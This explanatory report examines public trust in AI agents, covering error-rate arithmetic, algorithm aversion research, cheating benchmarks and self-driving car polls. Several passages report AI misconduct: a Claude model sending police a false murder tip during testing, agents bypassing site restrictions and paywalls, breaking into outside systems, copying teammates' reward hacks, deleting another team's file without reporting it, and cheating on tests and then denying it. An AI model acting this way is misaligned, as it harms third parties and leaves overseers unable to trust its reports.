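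In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a police site that collects tips on unsolved murders and filled in the form as if it might know something about one. The police found out only when Anthropic told them on October 7, almost twelve weeks later. They then found the tip marked as spam in the site's records and learned that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

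The police said in a statement that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Police officials also met representatives of Anthropic, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The wider disclosure prompted the Trump administration to warn AI companies to secure their systems, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026).

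Responsibility was unusually clear here because Anthropic had built the model, set the task and run the test, and no customer had given a vague instruction or a broad permission. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. If a customer's agent had sent the tip while doing research for a podcast about unsolved crimes, the police might have found it harder to tell who was responsible.

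The case also shows that nobody can answer for an action until somebody notices it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for earlier, more serious cases, in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 records of the model's work and found three incidents. It didn't identify a fourth, from January, until August, because the first search had overlooked some of the records. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Ruth couldn't run a search like that, so she would depend on the company to find such an action and tell her.

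Most of the behaviour in the October report was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise complete a task. Persistence makes error rates harder to interpret. If the tester counts only finished tasks, an agent that gets around a paywall to finish a research task may score better than one that stops and reports the problem, even though the website's owner would prefer the one that stopped.

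### Opinion before and after the incidents

The available polls don't show that incidents like these have damaged trust in agents, though they plausibly could. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins on July 30 and the fourth on September 9. On September 30, Quinnipiac reported that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its poll in March. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that views of AI were more favourable in early October, at 46 percent positive and 45 percent negative, than in September, at 42 and 51 percent.

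Neither comparison can show that the incidents had no effect. A lot else happened in those months, including a White House summit with AI companies and public calls from AI leaders to slow development. People were also using AI more, which usually goes with a better opinion of it. Two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by four points by chance, so a small loss of trust could have gone unnoticed. Gallup found that Americans had become less positive about AI this year, but it is hard to tell how much of that, if any, came from news about agents.

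Both comparisons also ended before the October disclosure. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives an AP-NORC figure of 64 percent from the day before the disclosure, which would be a useful baseline if AP-NORC repeated the question. KTRH's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), published on October 21, reports that 57 percent of Americans viewed AI negatively. Pollsters use different questions and samples, so the 12-point difference between that figure and Navigator's 45 percent is not evidence that the false tip turned people against AI.

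The questions are also too broad to measure trust in agents. Someone could become much more wary of giving an agent their bank login and still expect AI in general to do more good than harm. To detect that change, a pollster would have to ask the same people, before and after an incident, which tasks they would let an agent do unsupervised.

### What greater accuracy would leave unsolved

Each of these worries has a part that better AI could reduce and a part that depends on what companies and governments do.

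| Worry | Better AI could reduce | Law or business would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Attacks that work by fooling the agent | What the company may keep, infer and share |
| Loyalty | Bad bargaining and poor choices | Commissions and other rewards for favouring a seller |
| Responsibility | The number of mistakes to argue about | Who must explain a mistake and who pays for it |

The two columns affect each other, because rules about who pays for mistakes can change how many an agent makes. Suppose an extra check costs 5 cents per purchase and prevents a $200 mistake in 1 purchase out of 1,000. The check is worth adding because it saves an average of 20 cents per purchase. If the company has to refund mistakes, it gets that saving and has good reason to add the check. If customers bear the loss, the company pays the 5 cents and gains only if they notice that its agent has become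 safer, which most never would because the mistakes are so rare.

Liability works less well for problems that customers can't see. Ruth won't claim back €8 for a hotel if she doesn't know that the agent passed over a cheaper one. Requiring the company to disclose its commissions would help her more, as would an outside audit that compared thousands of bookings.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. But respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about autonomous agents doing it (33 percent). Many may have been thinking of cyberattacks, and standards against those wouldn't necessarily help Ruth get a refund.

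## How people respond to errors and how few they accept

Even after a refund for an agent's mistake, the user has to decide whether to give the agent another task. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision mostly with algorithms that make statistical forecasts. They found that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are worse, a tendency they call *algorithm aversion*.

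### The algorithm aversion experiments

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played the role of admissions officers. They used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

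Before the main task, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the correct answer each time. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, a third group saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

Choosing the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even this group was less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its forecasts, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

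Pride in one's own forecasts doesn't fully explain this. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and watching the model still made them less willing to choose it. Watching the model had the same effect in an online study where 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, even though human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

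Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Confidence ratings in the airline study support this. On a five-point scale, participants' confidence in the model was 3.75 in the control group and 3.34 among those who had watched it. Their confidence in themselves was 2.92 in the control group and 2.78 among those who had only made their own forecasts, a difference that could be due to chance.

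Answers to another question in the same study give less support to the idea of a double standard. Participants estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

| Forecaster | Estimate by people who had seen no forecasts | Estimate by people who had seen this forecaster's results | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| The participant | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

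Both estimates were about half as high among people who had seen the results, so by this measure people learned as much from their own errors as from the model's. Both were still far too high, so participants were right to lose confidence in the model. Their only mistake was betting on the worse forecaster, and many did not make it. Among participants who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would, 63 percent of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, as did 55 percent of those who had.

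The experiments are a better guide to frequent errors than to rare ones. The model missed the exact rank of a state 88 percent of the time, so participants repeatedly saw it miss. Someone using a good travel agent, human or AI, mostly sees bookings that work. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use an algorithm that was nearly perfect. Follow-up experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* support them. The aversion disappeared as the errors people saw the AI make became smaller, as it should if people were objecting to the AI's performance.

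Participants also rated people above the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This belief could greatly affect how people judge agents' errors. A human assistant who books the wrong week will probably check the dates twice next time. If Ruth, the architect, thinks her agent will repeat the mistake, she has more reason to distrust the agent than she would a human assistant who made the same mistake.

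### When people prefer an algorithm

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often give its advice more weight than a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. It was the same number in both cases and almost exactly right. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

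weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would therefore typically have moved to about 156 on an algorithm's advice and 154 on other people's. Participants in other experiments also favoured the algorithm when they predicted how popular songs would be and whom a stranger would find attractive. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than the public did.

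These results are consistent with the earlier ones. As Logg and colleagues point out, the control groups in the aversion experiments also chose the algorithm more often than the human. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors.

Larger reviews suggest that the task matters too. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, by Jackson Lu and colleagues covering 163 studies. They argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need for the decision to be tailored to them. MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) gives forecasting stock trends as an example of a task for which people readily turn to AI. For a medical diagnosis, patients may want a doctor who considers their particular circumstances. By the same reasoning, people may be more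 willing to let an agent find the cheapest flight to Lisbon than reply to an irritated client.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (Cohen's *d* = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. They conclude that the resistance depends strongly on context, is changing fast, and often results from how researchers study it. An average aversion that small can't explain why most shoppers refuse to let AI buy things automatically, so other reasons, such as money and control, must account for most of that refusal.

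### How much one error should matter

It is reasonable to lose some confidence in an agent after it makes a mistake. The rarer a user thought mistakes were, the more a single one should change her mind. Suppose Ruth believes that her agent gets 1 task in 1,000 wrong, and holds this opinion as firmly as if she had watched it do 100 tasks. By Bayes' rule, after *t* more tasks with *e* errors, her estimate of the error rate should be

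(100 × 0.001 + e) / (100 + t).

If the next task goes well, the estimate falls only from 0.00100 to 0.00099. If it goes wrong, the estimate jumps to 1.1/101, or about 1 in 92, and the agent would then need 999 successes in a row to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. Ruth could reasonably become much more cautious after one bad booking, even if the agent was unlucky.

The jump is so large because her opinion was based on little evidence. If it had been based on the equivalent of 100,000 tasks, perhaps because she had seen a reliable record of other people's bookings, the same failure would raise her estimate of the failure rate only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 990. Users who overreact to single errors may therefore need good public records more than reassurance.

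People may keep using a product even after they lower their estimate of it. The daily chatbot users whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed mostly kept their habits after bad failures because they valued what the chatbot did for them.

### How many errors people say they accept

Germans say they would accept far fewer errors from an algorithm than they expect it to make. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in person. For example, respondents imagined 100 insolvent people, estimated how many of them Schufa, the main German credit agency, would mistakenly rate as solvent, and then gave the highest number of such mistakes they would accept. They answered similar questions about solvent people, and about predictions of whether an offender would reoffend, a job applicant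 was suitable or an insured person lived healthily.

People expected about 20 to 30 errors in 100 but would accept only 5 to 7. The gap between expected and acceptable errors was smallest for credit, at 14 percentage points, and largest for offenders wrongly judged unlikely to reoffend, at 21.

This strictness mostly applies to human experts too. For every topic except credit, half of the respondents answered about a human expert instead of an algorithm, and there was no consistent difference in how many errors they accepted. Respondents over 29 would tolerate one or two more errors in 100 from a person, while younger respondents would tolerate about four more from an algorithm. A user who demands a very low error rate from an AI agent may want the same from a human assistant, though she may never have thought about it.

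Rebitschek and colleagues also conclude that most people underestimate how often these algorithms are wrong. That is true of predictions about reoffending, where 61 percent of respondents underestimated the error rate. For credit scoring, only 46 percent underestimated it, while 33 percent overestimated it.

People may not realize what the error rates they accept would mean in practice. In a typical group of 1,000 Germans, about 21 fail to repay a loan within a year. Going by the average answers, respondents wanted the algorithm to catch 20 of them and would let it wrongly flag 58 of the other 979. An algorithm that met both limits would flag 78 people, about three-quarters of whom would be good customers. Someone who accepts "6 errors in 100" might well reject an algorithm if they knew that three out of four of its alarms would be wrong.

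Swedes were stricter still about medical AI. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* reports a survey sent in spring 2025 to 1,000 randomly selected people, half of them physicians. About 225 physicians and 155 members of the public completed it. They judged how often it would be acceptable for AI to miss or misjudge a case, compared with current healthcare. Both groups wanted AI to be more accurate than people are now. For serious situations such as chest pain, many members of the public wanted no missed cases at all, while physicians accepted a small margin of error.

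A limit of zero for one kind of error is easy to meet and has little value. Rasmus Arvidsson, a general practitioner and one of the researchers, says that to build an AI that never misses a serious disease you "just make it say that everyone is sick". Similarly, an agent could avoid every wrong payment by never paying for anything. Fewer than a third of the public sample replied, so the survey is a rough guide to Swedish opinion. People who demand perfection in an emergency may also accept far more errors when an agent books a hotel.

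*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) found that people have stricter standards for AI accuracy at work than in their personal lives. The survey covered 300 adults in four English-speaking countries in September 2024, and 170 of them rated the importance of accurate AI in both settings.

| Importance of accurate AI | At work | In private life |
|---|---|---|
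| "Extremely important" | 24% | 9% |
| "Very" or "extremely important" | 67% | 33% |
| Average on a five-point scale | 3.86 | 3.08 |

These figures show how the two settings compare but not how many errors people would accept, and respondents had to decide for themselves what "accurate" meant. In 2024, most of them were probably thinking of AI that gives answers rather than agents. The two standards are harder to apply separately to a personal agent, because the same inbox may hold a client's complaint and a dinner invitation.

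None of these surveys asked about agents. The German question also asked for errors out of 100, so a person who would accept 1 in 1,000 had to answer zero or one. To learn whether people can tell a good agent from an excellent one, a pollster would need to ask about errors in 10,000 tasks and say how bad each error was.

### Why small error rates add up

In the earlier example, an agent that got 1 action in 100 wrong spoiled about a quarter of Ruth's 30-action trips, and longer tasks fail more often. If errors are again independent and any error spoils the task, an agent that gets a share *p* of its actions wrong will complete a task of *k* actions with probability

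(1 − p)ᵏ ≈ e^(−pk).

| Actions in the task | 99% reliable per action | 99.9% reliable | 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

The approximation depends only on *p* times *k*, so the same numbers recur along the diagonals. If developers give an agent tasks ten times as long, they have to cut the error rate of each action to a tenth to keep the share of failed tasks the same. A user who starts giving a much better model bigger jobs may therefore see no improvement.

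The formula also converts the German limits into a standard for agents. A fairly tolerant person who accepts 5 failures in 100 tasks, each of which takes 100 actions, needs an agent that gets no more than about 1 action in 2,000 wrong. An agent that gets 99.9 percent of its actions right would not meet that standard.

Errors are often not independent. Suppose an agent gets 1 action in 100 wrong on average, but its errors come in runs of ten because one misread date causes errors in every action that depends on it. About 90 percent of 100-action tasks would then have no errors, compared with 37 percent if errors were independent. Users would see fewer failures, but those failures would be much worse and users would remember them longer.

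Mistakes can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". If a company uses a team of agents to plan a trip, multiplying their separate error rates could badly underestimate the chance that several go wrong together.

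### What a clean record proves

A user who has never seen her agent make an error knows less about its error rate than she might think. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

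p ≈ 3/n.

After *n* tasks without an error, a user can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free tasks. Ruth takes two trips a month, so after a year of 24 trips without an error she can rule out only rates above about 12 percent. At that pace she would need 125 years to rule out 1 in 1,000.

The limit is not a best guess. An agent with 24 perfect trips behind it probably gets far fewer than 12 percent wrong, especially if it also does well for other people. But whether caution makes sense depends on what the worst plausible rate would cost. In the earlier example, it cost Ruth 50 cents of her time to check an action, and she caught nine in ten errors that would each have cost $200. Checking for errors pays if

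p × 0.9 × $200 > $0.50,

which is true for any error rate above 1 in 360. She would need about 1,080 clean tasks before her own experience alone could make her 95 percent confident that checking was a waste of time. If an error would cost $5,000, checking pays down to a rate of 1 in 9,000, and she would need about 27,000 clean tasks.

A person who keeps checking an agent that its maker describes as 99.9 percent reliable may be acting rationally. She may have no good way to confirm the figure, or her tasks may be harder than the ones the company tested. This caution is based on performance, even though it may look like stubbornness, because enough evidence should end it. Few users will do the arithmetic, though, and some would keep checking even after 27,000 tasks without an error.

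The rule also assumes that users notice every error. If they notice only a share *d* of errors, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). A user who spots one error in ten would need 30,000 apparently clean tasks to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Asking the agent does not always reveal what the user missed. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on security tasks, and most would not admit it when testers asked.

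Companies can measure error rates much more easily than their customers can. A product that performs millions of tasks a week could complete 3,000 of them within minutes, so its maker could measure even a very low error rate if it had a reliable way to detect errors. The shortage of evidence is mainly a problem for individual users, and publishing the results of independent checks would help a lot.

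### Measured failure rates

Independent tests show very large differences between current agents. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further details and results. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

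| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Several of these models would meet the standard set in the German survey, and the worst would miss it by a wide margin. But even an agent that cheated at a rate of 0.8 percent would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 such tasks, if each task were independent. The rate in everyday use could be much lower, because a test of cheating has to give the agent an opportunity to cheat and many errands don't.

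The figures are also less precise than they look. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1 percent. Repeating each scenario helps measure how an agent behaves in that situation but provides little information about situations the testers didn't include. If an agent never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from real tasks, then by the 3/*n* rule it could still be prone to cheat in up to about 12 percent of the situations it might meet.

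Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest. It has a written policy on this conflict and publishes its data for others to check.

An agent that rarely cheats can still be bad at its job or vulnerable to attackers. If it misreads "Thursday" and books the wrong flight, it has failed the user without cheating. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the leading OpenAI models but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions. Ruth might reasonably prefer a model that cheats slightly more if her agent reads a lot of email from strangers.

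Cheating can also distort other tests by making unsuccessful agents look successful. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 leading models on a security benchmark and found an average pass rate of 41.5 percent, which fell to 26.1 percent when passes that involved cheating were excluded. A buyer who relied on the published score would have expected nearly 60 percent more successes than the models had honestly achieved.

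User reports give a better idea of what goes wrong outside the laboratory, though not of how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, mostly from websites popular with programmers. Nobody has verified the incidents. An AI model sorted them by type and severity, rating 79 percent as negligible or minor and 3.4 percent (121 cases) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The 3.4 percent is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went well, and it is an unreliable estimate of the share of failures that are severe, because people seldom post about trivial ones.

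The most common specific label in that collection was "overeagerness", applied to 43 percent of the reports, and 17 percent involved destructive actions. To measure the failures that matter to someone like Ruth, testers would have to give an agent realistic errands in a copy of her accounts, compare what it did with what she had authorized, and estimate the cost of the damage.

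## Self-driving cars as a test of attitudes at low accident rates

Driverless taxis are the best test so far of whether fewer errors make people comfortable with an unsupervised machine. The passenger names a destination, and nobody in the car supervises the driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 US cities, according to the technology industry group NetChoice. Researchers have compared its crashes with those of human drivers, and pollsters have asked about self-driving cars since before the service began.

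### The crash record

The newest outside comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), comes from IIHS, a research institute that American car insurers fund. It compares about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places over the same period. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small.

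These figures depend partly on the researchers' judgement. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore went through 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and kept the 22 percent they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate a rate for its competitors.

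Waymo's own analysis covers more than 220 million miles driven through March 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives the percentage reductions in crashes, and EVwire gives the number of crashes avoided. Dividing the number avoided by the percentage reduction gives a rough estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Subtracting the number avoided from that estimate gives Waymo's approximate total.

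| Kind of crash | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 48 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 373 | 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 862 | 155 |

The 94 percent figure is based on about three crashes, so chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent, which is still large. Insurance data also show a large reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of the latest cars.

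Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites a RAND Corporation estimate that it could take billions of miles of driving to prove that self-driving cars have fewer fatal crashes.

### Fear over the same years

The motoring association AAA has repeatedly asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) and Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) report early results. Later results appear in CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) and an article by Kelley Blue Book.

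| AAA survey | Afraid | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | About 75% | 19% |
| Late 2017 | 63% | Not reported |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Not reported |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% |

Fear has risen and fallen by ten points or more, but in 2025 it was about the same as in late 2017, before the public could hail a driverless taxi. The rise in 2018 followed fatal crashes involving Uber's and Tesla's driving systems. The fall from 66 to 61 percent may be due to chance, since the 2025 survey alone had a margin of error of 4.4 points. AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general, so a driver thinking of a Tesla may answer differently from one thinking of a Waymo.

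Other polls show no clear improvement either. In *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, James compares Gallup polls from 2018 and October 2025. The share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28 to 19 percent, although more people expected such cars to become common soon. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a confidence index of 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car.

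Waymo's business grew about tenfold in two years, by NetChoice's count, though a small minority of the public can supply that many riders. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that in 2026 Americans' impression of the company worsened while more of them considered using it.

### How safe people say a car must be

Shariff and colleagues tried to measure how much safety people require, in three studies with a total of 4,566 participants. In the first, 1,745 Americans gave the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about an Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. The scale ran from 0 percent, meaning as many accidents as the average driver, to 100 percent, meaning none. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average.

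Participants also estimated what share of accidents would be prevented if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more of the car, and this rating predicted their answers better than age or gender did. Participants also demanded more of a car than of a human driver, though the difference was clear only at the 75 and 90 percent levels.

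Most people can be right to consider themselves safer drivers than average. Suppose a tenth of drivers caused half of all accidents. The other nine-tenths would have 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent, of the average accident rate, and each could truthfully say that 44 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Bad drivers also had no way to rate themselves below average on the scale.

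The second study, with 896 Americans, avoided both problems by measuring safety as the percentage of drivers a person or car was safer than. The typical participant claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers, although half of all drivers must be below the median. Again, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety, and at most levels of safety fewer people would accept a self-driving car than a human driver. The preference reversed at the bottom of the scale, where 19 people would ride in a self-driving car however badly it ranked, compared with one who would accept such a human driver.

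The third study tested whether overconfidence causes people to demand safer self-driving cars. In May 2018, half of 1,925 online workers first read that people tend to overrate themselves, with driving as one example. This lowered their rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then demanded less safety from a human driver, but there was no detectable drop in what they demanded from a self-driving car. Part of the correlation between overconfidence and the safety people want from the car may come from people who favour high numbers on any scale.

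On average, participants in the third study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68 percent. These demands are 29 and 18 points above the median driver. The 11-point difference between them reflects algorithm aversion, which therefore accounts for at most about two-fifths of the excess demanded of the car. The real share is probably smaller, because the averages include people who had read about overconfidence and lowered their demands only for humans. Most of the strictness applies to any other driver, human or automated, much as Germans were about as strict with human experts as with algorithms.

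Waymo may already meet many people's stated standard. The median participant in the first study claimed to drive well enough to eliminate 66 percent of accidents, and IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes. The two figures cover somewhat different accidents, but they suggest that about half of those participants should consider Waymo's cars at least as safe as their own driving. But in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 Americans, 8 percent thought a driverless car was safer to ride in than a car they drove themselves, and 9 percent saw no difference.

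Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when a real car arrives. The researchers also doubt that safety is the best way to sell these cars. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is about 1 in 600, so a car that removed 80 percent of the risk would lower it to 1 in 3,000. That would save many lives across a country, but one passenger would hardly notice the lower risk, while an easier commute would be obvious.

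### People who have ridden

People who have ridden in a self-driving car are far more comfortable with the idea of riding in one than people who haven't. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 72 percent of riders would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of non-riders. Pew counted only those who would be extremely or very comfortable, and found 40 percent among riders and 5 percent among non-riders.

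Self-selection could explain that whole gap, even if riding changed nobody's mind. In the Batur and Pendyala survey, about 25 percent of adults were comfortable riding alone and only 7 percent had ever ridden, so all the riders could have been comfortable before their first ride. Riders also weren't typical of adults in general. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education.

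Comparing cities avoids some of this problem, because residents see the cars whether or not they want to. InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis* reports a 2024 J.D. Power study in which 76 percent of riders were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle. Among non-riders, 34 percent were confident in cities with driverless taxis and 20 percent in the general population. Mass Transit reports a poll of registered voters in San Francisco in which 42 percent considered self-driving cars a good thing and 18 percent reacted negatively. But *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most people in Los Angeles County remain skeptical of the cars' safety, and that only 5 percent had used one in the period the survey covered.

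IIHS found a much larger safety advantage in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, so opinion doesn't simply follow the local record. San Franciscans see more of the cars in a smaller area, and may have liked new technology more to begin with.

If riding does reassure people, it can't be because they have learned the accident rate. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have about one police-reportable crash per 250,000 miles, or one per 50,000 five-mile rides. By the 3/*n* rule, a passenger would need about 150,000 rides without a crash to be confident that the car was safer than that. Riders more likely notice how the car brakes and turns, or just get used to the empty driver's seat. Those may be sensible reasons to feel calmer, but a car with a much worse accident rate could reassure them just as well.

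Three-quarters of Americans want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, and the same share want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were as likely as non-riders to want both, even though riders were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable.

### Ignorance, disbelief and other objections

People may still fear self-driving cars because they have never heard of the crash record, because they don't believe it, or because they accept it but object anyway. In the YouGov poll, 65 percent thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7 percent chose the driverless car. Most Americans' view therefore conflicts with Waymo's record, but the published questions don't show whether they had heard of it.

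There is some evidence that people distrust self-driving cars because they don't know how rarely they crash. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and Shariff and colleagues note that none of those deaths got nearly as much attention as the one caused by an Uber test car. A person who follows the news may hear about every strange driverless crash and never see a crash rate. More general knowledge hasn't raised confidence much, though. In J.D. Power's surveys, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent between 2024 and 2026, while the confidence index didn't move. However, people can know what full automation is without knowing how often driverless cars crash.

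People might also reasonably doubt figures from the company selling the rides, but they don't dismiss all crash data. Hawkins, in *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis*, describes a March 2026 poll of 2,081 Americans by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group. After seeing the crash records of Tesla's and Waymo's robotaxis side by side, 69 percent said they were less likely to consider riding in a Tesla robotaxi. This may be because bad news is easier to believe, or because many respondents already disliked Tesla.

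Few people accept driverless cars' safety record but still refuse to ride in one. In the YouGov poll, 19 percent thought a driverless car was safer than an average human driver or saw no difference, while 55 percent would probably or definitely not ride in one. Even if everyone in that 19 percent refused to ride, they would make up only about a third of the refusers, and the true share must be lower because some of them would surely ride.

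People who doubt that robotaxis are safe might still refuse to ride in one if they were convinced. In the March poll, 53 percent said they would not take a robotaxi, and 42 percent said they would never consider it even when told to assume that the technology was "100 percent safe". Taken literally, these answers imply that perfect safety would remove only about a fifth of the refusals. Offered a choice between a perfectly safe robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver, 12 percent chose the robotaxi and 56 percent chose the human driver. When the robotaxi was $5 cheaper, 19 percent chose it and 48 percent chose the human driver.

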